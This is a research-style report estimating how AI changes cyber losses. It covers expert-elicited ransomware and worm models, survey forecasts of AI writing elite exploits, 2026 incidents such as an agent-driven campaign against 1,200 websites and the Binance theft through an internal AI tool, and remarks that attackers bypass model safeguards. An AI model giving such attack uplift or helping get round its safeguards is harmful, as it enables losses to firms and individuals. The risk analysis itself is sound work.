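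### Nine attacks with and without AI

Murray and colleagues built each scenario from a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The last column of the table gives the change in expected annual loss when attackers have full use of the best AI of October 2025.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected annual loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Rose most |
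| OC2 | Extortion with data stolen using bought passwords | Rose |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to ransomware gangs | Rose |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Rose |
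| OC5 | Theft of weapons designs from a defence contractor | Fell |

The rise in seven of the nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

Their fullest example is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the loss without AI, they started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, which are groups that attack with software rented from a larger gang. They narrowed these to about ten groups by assuming that about 200 had ten or so members, that 40% of those attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw.

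They had three rough estimates of how often each group attacks. The hours of work per attack suggested 150 attempts a year, past successes suggested 350, and the steady income that a team needs to stay motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200. Nine steps in each attack can fail, and their chances of success, from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for gathering the data, multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the average ransom is only $165,000 because most victims refuse to pay. Multiplying the factors gives the baseline:

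**10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year**

To add AI to their risk models, Murray and colleagues had to link what a model can do in tests to what attackers could do with it. They used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one, then estimate how many groups would attack, how often, and how likely each step would be to succeed.

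They asked about two levels of AI ability in particular. One was the level of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles in Anthropic's tests and an OpenAI system found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws. The other was the level of an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for ransomware against small firms, which they revised after discussing them in a workshop. This took so long that for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it answer as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

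Each expert, real or simulated, gave a most likely value and a range for every factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

### What the ransomware figures add up to

Murray and colleagues published full figures only for ransomware against small firms. Each total in the table is the product of the factors' most likely values, calculated before rounding. The two columns for AI use the language model's estimates.

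| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With the AI of October 2025, the loss is about 2.5 times the baseline. Volume uplift is 1.3, efficacy uplift is 1.7, and the damage per success rises slightly. With an AI that solves both benchmarks, the loss is 5.7 times the baseline, and volume and efficacy uplift are each about 2.2. In this scenario, AI adds harm about equally through more attempts and through better ones.

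The simulation's estimate is much less precise. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated losses fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and the most likely total was $103 million. That total can't be compared directly with the baseline to show whether AI made a difference, even though the two are almost the same. The baseline was calculated by simple multiplication, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

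### No steady link with skill

Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase. Phishing rose most at the October 2025 level because, according to the simulated experts, AI could already research people and write them personalized messages. For sabotage of a large electricity company, the experts thought current AI could not help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve both benchmarks probably could.

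The reasons for the increase also varied. According to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI gave attackers new abilities in some scenarios, helped them work faster in others, and in others mainly made it easier to become an attacker.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed most. The simulated experts thought that extra attacks would attract the police and require more servers. This conflicts with Murphy and Stone's view that a shortage of trained people limits the number of attacks. Some human experts thought that AI could take over the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, while others doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

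The experts also disagreed about how many new groups would form. Technical skill may not be the hardest requirement for joining a ransomware gang, since LockBit, the most active one in 2022, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. A group that worked alone would avoid the deposit but would have no reputation, so victims might not believe its threats. If requirements like these are harder to meet than technical skill, AI will add fewer ransomware groups than its technical abilities suggest.

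Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims. For ransomware, it mostly did not, as the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The results for electricity companies were mixed, because more attackers went after large companies but successful attacks increased more against small ones.

### Why the models say little about catastrophes

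The apparent fall in losses from OC5 espionage is partly an artefact of the method. For quantities such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this average:

**Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

A narrower range can lower the average even when nobody has predicted that AI will make attacks less common. For example, if the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the baseline range is 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If the language model gives the same most likely number with AI but a range of only 5 to 20, the average falls to 10.8. Something similar happened in the espionage scenario, where the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and all four factors fell.

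They also gave a real reason for a fall. The AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down a team of elite hackers, though they added that such a team could probably limit the problem. The same narrowing of ranges affected ransomware against large firms and some factors in other scenarios, so even the order of the scenarios is doubtful.

The language model also gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, than human experts did. For ransomware against small firms, where both gave estimates, its quantities were up to 70% lower, though its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. The experts' estimated increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The biggest volume uplifts were in OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft, so underestimated quantities would matter most there.

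Extreme losses are a more serious problem for the comparison with catastrophes. All the distributions have a fixed maximum, which matters little for attacks on small firms but more for attacks on power grids, where one successful attack could harm a million customers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that modelling the tail separately would be better.

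None of the nine scenarios involves a worm, and the method would be hard to apply to one. It compares losses with AI to losses without it, which is impossible for an attack that has never happened, because the baseline is zero and there is nothing to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. The method would be hard to apply to an individual releasing a worm as destructive as NotPetya for much the same reason, since Johansmeyer's list includes no worm released by an individual since 2004.

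The October 2025 results are also out of date. AI models have since far exceeded the benchmark scores those results were based on, and Halstead and Righetti describe a dramatic improvement in writing exploits with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. The figures for an AI that solves both benchmarks are probably the better guide now. But experts had to guess at the effects of such a system before anyone had seen one, and the human experts were less certain about more capable AI.

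Assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not respond also raises the estimates. Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would test the estimates better than more expert opinion would, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a plan to publish predictions before such experiments take place.

Even if the ratios were right, we could not use them to determine which kind of attack adds the most in financial losses. The $104 million baseline for ransomware against small firms is about 0.02% of GovAI's central estimate for all everyday cybercrime, so a large percentage rise in this narrow scenario could add less than a small percentage rise in a broad one. Murray and colleagues say that estimating the change in total cyber risk would take many more models.

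### The skill that worm writers lack

Halstead and Righetti instead studied one type of catastrophe in depth, asking what would happen if AI could write elite exploits. Their full definition of an elite exploit requires it to work against more than ten million systems and give the attacker at least an administrator's control.

Most of the surveyed experts and forecasters agreed that writing the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work on a destructive worm, often by a factor of ten or more. The 2017 leak of American exploits was a natural experiment in what attackers do without that step. WannaCry and NotPetya both used the leaked exploits, and they are the only worms on Johansmeyer's list since 2009.

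The leak is also some evidence against them. It made the exploits available to everyone, yet both worms came from states. If getting the exploits had been the only obstacle, we might have expected an individual to release a worm too. Something else, perhaps the remaining technical work or the fear of arrest, may have held individuals back, but it is hard to tell from only two cases.

Halstead and Righetti defined a hypothetical test result, "Elite Exploit Uplift", that would count as a dangerous level of ability. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of individual professional hackers, who can reach at most OC2, to find flaws and write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By their count of such hackers, between 2,500 and 25,000 people could do this if they tried.

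Some of them probably would. Halstead and Righetti judged that about a quarter of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list were clearly meant to make money and that another quarter may have been meant to cause widespread destruction. About one in eight seems to have been a demonstration of skill. States have more to lose, because a worm can spread back to their own country or their allies, and a team that can build one could be spying instead. These concerns matter less during an active war, as NotPetya suggests.

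### From willing hackers to expected losses

For each of five classes of attacker, Halstead and Righetti multiplied two probabilities. Capability is the chance that a member of the class could launch a data-destroying worm within a year, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would want to. The product, p, is the chance of an attack from that class. They then combined the classes:

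**Expected damage from the first attack = (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)) × damage per attack**

The part in the outer brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks in a given year. Adding the five probabilities would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI the top three classes have yearly chances of attacking of 1%, 2% and 2%, and the bottom two have none. The total chance of an attack is 4.9%. If an attack with a worm does $20 billion in damage, the expected damage is about $1 billion a year. Now suppose that AI raises the chance for individual professional hackers from zero to 20%, and the chances for the top three classes to 5%, 3% and 2%. The total chance rises to 28% and the expected damage to $5.6 billion a year, so AI adds about $4.6 billion a year, mostly through the individual hackers.

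The calculation covers only the first attack because later ones are hard to predict. A major worm might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators.

The formula also handles large numbers of attackers badly. Suppose ten hackers are willing to release a worm and each has a 25% chance of being able to write it. If their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. But the formula multiplies a capability of 25% by a willingness close to 100% and gives only about 25%. Halstead and Righetti treat everyone in a class as equally capable for simplicity, and they say in retrospect that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. This omission is significant when comparing many attackers with a few, and it probably makes their estimate too low.

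### What the respondents expected

The estimates came from Halstead and Righetti and from a small survey. They invited 33 people, who were either cybersecurity experts or "superforecasters" (people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments). In the summer of 2025, 21 responded, 13 of them superforecasters. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 17 responded, only four of them experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' estimates, then answered questions about capability and willingness. Halstead and Righetti supplied the formula's damage figures.

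The formula implies that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first attack. The estimate assumes that anyone can download the AI and run it without safeguards, and that defenders get no benefit from it.

Respondents to the first wave also estimated the risk without the formula. With Elite Exploit Uplift, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of the total damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These totals include attacks after the first, which helps explain why they are higher than the formula's result.

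The respondents' answers also imply high losses without AI. If the total with AI were $20 billion a year, a two- to fivefold rise would mean they expected $4 billion to $10 billion a year without it. On GovAI's figures, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or less than $0.6 billion a year spread over 2005 to 2024. Respondents must have expected worms to become more common or much worse. That isn't unreasonable, since a single $100 billion worm every 25 years would average $4 billion a year, but it means their answers depend heavily on events that have never happened.

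The sample was so small that one or two people could change a median. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents disagreed most about whether states would be willing to release worms and how capable the middle classes of attacker are. We can take at most an order of magnitude from the results.

### Safeguards and the arrival of Mythos

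Halstead and Righetti also asked about two ways to reduce the risk. A developer could keep the model on its own servers, with safeguards that block dangerous requests, or it could give trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely.

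Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, because sophisticated ones could get around them. The most capable states can already write elite exploits, so much of the extra danger comes from individuals who can't. Safeguards that stopped those individuals could prevent much of the added harm even if they had no effect on states. However, Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models because determined attackers could still bypass the ones on leading AI systems. Those attackers may include professional hackers.

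Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. Some added that the benefit would largely disappear once everyone had the model. Early warning also only helps organisations that install updates promptly.

The median superforecaster expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. At the time of the survey, the leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Claude Mythos changed that in 2026, three years before the earlier forecast. Halstead and Righetti did not examine its exploits in depth, and they say AI has not met their definition because Anthropic has not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out that an unrestricted model of the same ability would meet it, and they now consider both forecasts conservative.

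So safeguards and limited access may be the only things preventing the situation that the survey's answers describe for 2026. A freely available model as capable as Mythos would remove both.

### How bad would catastrophes have to become?

GovAI's central estimate of the cost of everyday cybercrime is $500 billion a year, and its lowest estimate is $100 billion. If AI raised that cost by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year on the central estimate and $20 billion on the lowest. The 20% is an illustration, not a forecast. The table shows the factor by which yearly catastrophe losses would have to grow to add the same amounts.

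| Catastrophe losses without AI | To add $20 billion a year | To add $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion a year, the record since 2005 | 8 times | 34 times |
| $7 billion a year, the cyber kittens curve up to $2 trillion | 4 times | 15 times |
| $13 billion a year, the whole record since 1998 | 2.5 times | 9 times |

Catastrophes could grow by these factors in frequency, size or both. Their yearly cost could rise from $3 billion to match the $100 billion if they became about six times as common and each was about six times as expensive.

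It may be easier to judge how plausible this is from the number of extra events:

| Cost of each extra event | To add $20 billion a year | To add $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, like NotPetya | 2 a year | 10 a year |
| $100 billion, a worst-case worm | 1 every 5 years | 1 a year |
| $3.5 trillion, the Lloyd's scenario | 1 every 175 years | 1 every 35 years |

The $1 billion to $10 billion from GovAI's formula falls short of both targets. It would equal a 0.2% to 2% rise in everyday cybercrime on the central estimate, or 1% to 10% on the lowest. The respondents' direct estimates come closer to the targets. If the total damage from worms tripled from $10 billion to $30 billion a year, the extra $20 billion would equal a 4% rise in everyday cybercrime on the central estimate, or 20% on the lowest.

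In one respect, this comparison overstates the expected harm from worms, because GovAI's figures apply only if Elite Exploit Uplift occurs and anyone can use the AI without safeguards. If there were a 50% chance of that in a given year, the extra expected damage would be half as large. On the central estimate, then, everyday cybercrime adds considerably more harm than worms if it rises by close to 20%.

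Several changes to the assumptions would reverse the order, or at least bring the two much closer:

- **AI has little effect on everyday losses.** Competition between criminals and better defences could keep the rise to a few percent. A 1% rise would add only $5 billion a year even on the central estimate.
- **The baseline is too high.** About $100 billion of the $500 billion is spending on defence, which would not automatically rise with the number of attacks. A 20% rise in the remaining $400 billion would add $80 billion.
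- **Individuals release worms as often as they used to.** Johansmeyer lists 14 catastrophes between 1998 and 2004, or two a year. At NotPetya's cost, two extra worms a year would add $20 billion, and at $50 billion each they would add $100 billion.
- **Much larger events are possible.** If AI added three percentage points to the yearly chance of a $3.5 trillion event, that alone would add $105 billion a year.
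- **Harm without a price counts too.** Both sides of the comparison leave it out, and some of the worst cases would come from state attackers.

None of these changes has to be extreme if several occur together. Suppose everyday cybercrime costs $200 billion a year and AI raises that by 5%, or $10 billion. One extra worm every ten years that causes $100 billion in damage would add the same amount per year on average.

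## Have attacks since 2025 become more numerous, more costly, or both?

Attacks since 2025 have probably become both more numerous and more costly, though the evidence that they are more numerous is better. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) includes a Reuters survey of 16 firms, most of which saw many more break-ins in October 2026 than in comparable periods. Americans' reported losses to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, mainly because more people filed complaints. The FBI blames a state for the largest recent theft, which cost the cryptocurrency exchange Binance $6.3 billion.

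Attempts, successful incidents and losses need separate counts. Different organisations count each of them, and one can rise while the others stay the same.

### Attempts

Nobody counts attempted attacks worldwide, since most fail without anyone noticing, but individual campaigns show how cheap attempts have become. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites on 25 September 2026. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, without further work from the hacker. The AI models cost about $5,000 to run, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per break-in. About 8% of the attempts succeeded.

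In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, a group makes 200 attempts a year, or at most 250 with AI. This hacker made more than 1,200 in a few weeks. One campaign can't refute an average, but it makes those figures look low. The success rates aren't comparable, because an attack in the model succeeds only if the group completes all nine steps, whereas here any break-in counted as a success. The hacker also may not have made money from all 100 companies breached.

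Another autonomous attack, on the AI coding platform OpenCode, had run nonstop for 48 hours when the platform's founder described it in October. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases.

An attacker's technical skill may no longer be a good guide to how dangerous such a campaign is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). They conclude that a better sign of a high-risk user is now orchestration, which means building software around a model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack on its own. The evidence for this comes mostly from one espionage group, which had the maximum score even though it used about as many techniques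 as a typical medium-risk user.

Attackers also have more software flaws to choose from. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. These figures don't measure the number of attacks, because a flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it once or many times.

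A dangerous software flaw may not lead to losses. Researchers used AI to find two dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Claims Journal reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use the flaws on a huge scale before website owners could install the fixes. On 26 October, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Claims Journal's 1 December account of October's attacks mentions the websites going offline but no losses from the flaws.

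The alarm may have prevented the attacks, since some website owners restricted access while they installed the fixes. Some intruders may also have got in undetected so far. So the lack of known victims is weak evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous.

### Successful incidents

The most recent counts of successful attacks come from companies that investigate break-ins. The table shows how the number of incidents in October 2026 had changed at some of the firms Reuters surveyed.

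| Firm | Change in incidents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

These firms sell help to victims, so they benefit when the threat looks large, but it would be odd for so many of them, in several countries, to invent an increase in the same month. The size of the increase is much less certain. Many firms put it between 30% and 100%, and they were describing one month, although Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes the survey as showing that data breaches had doubled since last year.

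Some of the most dramatic figures are for requests for help rather than incidents. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, saw requests to investigate suspected breaches triple, and GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers. Requests can exaggerate the increase in incidents when firms are full, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Counts of completed investigations can understate the increase, because a firm with no spare staff can't take on more cases.

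Rapid7's figures are the most direct evidence on whether many small attacks or a few severe ones are increasing. Its total number of incidents rose by 41% but the number of severe ones stayed level, so all of the growth came from lower-level intrusions, and the severe share fell by more than a quarter. At Sophos, the number of incidents was flat but billable hours rose by 23%, so the average case probably took more work. Neither firm's customers are representative of all organizations.

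Ransomware gangs may also be short of staff. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a gang, which replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." If many gangs are this busy, ransom payments will grow more slowly than break-ins. Victims could still lose more, because they may go longer without their files while the gang is too busy to take their payment. This is only one anecdote, though, from someone whose firm sells help with such attacks.

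### Losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes yearly figures for the United States, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts reported losses at $20.9 billion, up 26%. Complaints rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by about 7%, from roughly $19,300 to $20,700. The rise in complaints accounts for about two thirds of the growth in losses.

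These figures cover only what victims choose to report, as CyberScoop points out. If victims became more willing to report, complaints and reported losses would rise even without an increase in crime.

Complaints and losses also come from very different crimes. The table combines complaint counts from IC3 (2026) with that report's list of the ten costliest crime types. Phishing isn't on the list, so it must have cost less than the tenth entry, at $282 million. The ransomware loss figure comes from Trendflows.

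| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | Under $282 million | Under $1,500 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,000 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.3 billion | $19,000 |
| Technical support scams | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3 billion | $121,000 |
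| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | $110,000 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of complaints but less than 1.4% of losses. Doubling the number of phishing complaints would add at most $282 million in losses if the average loss stayed the same, while a 10% rise in investment fraud would add $860 million. Some phishing also leads to crimes listed elsewhere in the table, such as business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying them.

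The ransomware figure far understates the damage because, as Trendflows explains, it leaves out interrupted business and the cost of repairs. Murray and colleagues estimated that a successful attack on a small firm costs about $815,000, roughly 90 times the average in the FBI's data. At that rate, the 3,611 attacks would have cost $2.9 billion.

Reported ransomware losses also grew from $12.5 million in 2024 to $32.3 million in 2025, while complaints rose only from 3,156 to 3,611. Losses grew by 159%, not the 259% that Trendflows reports. One or two large ransoms could account for the extra $20 million, so the increase is poor evidence that the typical attack became more expensive.

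### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*).

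The operation took almost five months. In September, a fake recruiter held video interviews and sent out a work assignment containing malware that security software did not detect. The hackers also hid malicious software in an advertisement. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), these tricks gave them access to two engineers' computers. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach a credential for installing programs on the company's servers. They later installed their own program and used a third engineer's computer to withdraw the money. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first withdrawal.

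AI therefore played some part, but according to Binance, the hackers got in through the company's own AI tool. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers also use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). That would fit the fake interviews, but it doesn't show that AI made them more convincing. The stolen money reached a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of the analytics firm Elliptic thinks ordinary automation with human oversight did this, not an AI agent. None of this shows that the hackers needed AI to succeed.

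The final loss may be much smaller than $6.3 billion, because cryptocurrency companies and investigators froze about $3 billion. But even half the money would be an enormous loss for one company. The full amount is equal to 30% of the losses victims reported to the FBI for 2025, and is more than the $4.3 billion increase from 2024. Annual loss figures that included Binance would rise sharply in 2026 even if nothing else had changed.

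The analytics firm Chainalysis reports that the average loss from a North Korean cryptocurrency hack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If the second figure includes the Binance hack, it may be a poor measure of the typical loss. In a year with 40 hacks, for example, the Binance hack alone would contribute $159 million to the average.

The new record doesn't necessarily mean the hackers improved, either. The Binance theft was about 4.5 times as large as the Bybit one. If cryptocurrency thefts followed a power law with an exponent b of 0.74, as in the cyber kittens data, thefts of at least Binance's size would still be about a third as common as thefts of at least Bybit's. Nobody has shown that this exponent applies to cryptocurrency thefts, but when losses are this unequal, a new record will often be far above the old one.

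### Did AI cause the increase?

None of these counts shows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the rise in break-ins. Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents had made hackers much more effective. The attack on 1,200 websites is direct evidence that one person can now do what used to take a team. Kobie reports that the British prime minister said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI. But an attack that used AI might have been possible without it. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 describes a year-long climb in incidents but is wary of the idea that hackers with AI are overwhelming defenders.

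The evidence is weaker for reported losses. The FBI's latest report has a section on AI-related scams for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Even if none of these scams would have happened without AI, and there were none like them in 2024, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase in losses from 2024.

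The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written phishing emails got as many clicks as those written by human experts. The share could also be lower, because some of the scams would have worked even if a human had written the messages.

Changes other than AI could also have raised losses. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion. That $2.1 billion rise is about half of the total increase, and wider use of cryptocurrency, rather than AI, could explain some of it. A more convincing test would compare attacks that AI makes much easier with attacks it barely helps, before and after the release of a capable model.

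### What a few quiet years can show

No known cyberattack in 2025 or 2026 has cost anywhere near $100 billion. In the earlier example, such an attack had a yearly chance of 0.5%, or 1.6% if catastrophes became three times as common. The chance of two years without one is 99% in the first case and 97% in the second, so its absence hardly helps us tell the two cases apart. Even if the yearly chance had risen to 10%, the chance of no such attack in two years would be 81%.

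It would take 28 years without such an event to rule out a yearly chance of 10% with 95% confidence, and about 186 years to rule out a chance of 1.6%. Both AI and computer security will change many times in 186 years.

Smaller shared events could provide an earlier warning. The cyber kittens curve implies an event of at least $2 billion about every 4.2 years. At that rate, the chance of going 4.2 years without one is about 37%, but it falls to 5% if such events become three times as common. Smaller events would warn of enormous ones only if AI makes both more common. If AI helps mainly with elite exploits, the largest worms could become more likely while the number of smaller events barely changes.

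## Should the average or the worst case decide what counts as severe?

It would take decades to find out whether AI has made a $100 billion attack more likely, but developers and lawmakers have to decide now how much such an attack should count compared with losses that happen every year. They could rank all harms by expected annual loss or give the worst cases extra weight.

### The case for the average

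A developer who always picks the safeguard with the higher average savings will prevent the most damage in the long run. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent $2 billion of fraud a year. The other would prevent a $100 billion worm that has a 1% chance of appearing each year, saving $1 billion a year on average. Over a century, the first would save $200 billion. The second would save about $100 billion on average, but there is a 37% chance it would save nothing.

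The usual reason for departing from the average is that a large loss hurts more than its size in dollars suggests. Someone who loses half his savings suffers more than twice as much as someone with the same savings who loses a quarter. Economists often model this by assuming that an extra dollar matters half as much to a person with twice as much money. If a loss takes a share s of what the victim has, then each dollar lost counts for more than a dollar of a tiny loss by this factor:

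**Weight = −ln(1 − s) / s**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to two frauds and two of the extreme scenarios described earlier. Eling puts his most damaging scenario, the attack on hospitals, at 0.3% of American GDP. For the Lloyd's scenario, I assume world output is about $110 trillion a year.

| Loss | Who bears it | Share lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 fraud | A person with $25,000 in savings | 80% | 2.01 |
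| $20,000 fraud | A person with $100,000 in savings | 20% | 1.12 |
| $62 billion attack on hospitals | The US economy | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| $3.5 trillion attack on the financial system | The world economy | 3% | 1.02 |

On this measure, fraud against a person with few savings most deserves extra weight. A large economy can absorb a $62 billion loss, and Eling points out that the 2011 tsunami in Japan did about $210 billion of damage. The last two rows assume that everyone shares the loss evenly, which would not happen. Like the fraud, a worm that bankrupted thousands of small firms would deserve a higher weight.

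### Reasons to give extremes more weight

Damage also depends on how many victims need help at once. Suppose repair teams can restore 1,000 firms a week. If attackers hit 50,000 firms spread evenly over 50 weeks, each firm is working again in about a week. If they hit all 50,000 on the same day, the last firm waits 50 weeks and the average firm waits about 25. The same number of victims then lose about 25 times as much working time.

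Everyday attacks can exceed repair capacity too. If 1,000 firms can be repaired each week but attackers hit 1,100, the queue grows by 100 a week, and after a year a new victim waits about five weeks longer than the first ones did. Some of the companies that investigate break-ins were already turning victims away in October 2026. In either case, an analyst can count the longer wait as part of the average damage per successful attack. Limited repair capacity is therefore a weak reason to abandon averages, though it is a good reason to estimate damage more carefully.

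Irreversible harm is a harder problem for averaging, which lets good years make up for bad ones. That makes sense for money, but much less for deaths or for a weapons design that a rival state has already copied. Much cyber damage is reversible, so this argument applies to only some catastrophes. It also applies to some everyday crime, because a retired person who loses his savings may never earn them back.

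The average for catastrophes also depends on a maximum loss that nobody knows. As the worked example showed, raising that maximum changes the average far more than it changes the chance of a $100 billion event. That chance is therefore a useful second measure, although it still depends on the shape of the tail.

### Replies on behalf of everyday crime

Worst cases are easy to inflate because nobody can check the cost of an event that has never happened. Henderson and colleagues report that estimates of losses in extreme scenarios have ranged from 0.2% to 2% of GDP, partly because researchers had no common method. For an economy the size of the one Eling modelled, that would be roughly $40 billion to $400 billion. An analyst who assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 trillion attack adds $10 billion to the expected annual loss, and no data could refute that assumption.

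Ignoring everything unprecedented would also be a mistake, because it treats such events as impossible. A reasonable compromise is to give more weight to scenarios that stay close to real attacks. The $100 billion worm that Halstead and Righetti describe differs only modestly from worms that have actually spread, while a $10 trillion attack is much more speculative.

Everyday cybercrime is already doing harm, and GovAI's central estimate is that individuals lose about $200 billion a year to it. A loss of any given size hurts poorer people most. A rule that counts only catastrophes gives these victims no weight, however many there are.

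### What insurers do

Insurers have to plan for both the average and the worst case, because either can bankrupt them. Henderson and colleagues explain that insurers have enough data to price "attritional" risks, meaning one-off claims with no common cause, from a client's industry and size. Catastrophes are covered mainly by reinsurers, whose estimates of rare losses that hit many clients at once determine how much cover the whole market can offer. Cyber insurers pass an unusually large share of their risk to reinsurers because they are uncomfortable keeping it.

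The danger to this system comes from many clients claiming at once, not from a large loss at one company. The hack of the Marriott hotel group and the data breach at the bank Capital One probably used up all the insurance those companies had, about $350 million and $400 million respectively, but Henderson and colleagues consider such losses well within what the market can absorb.

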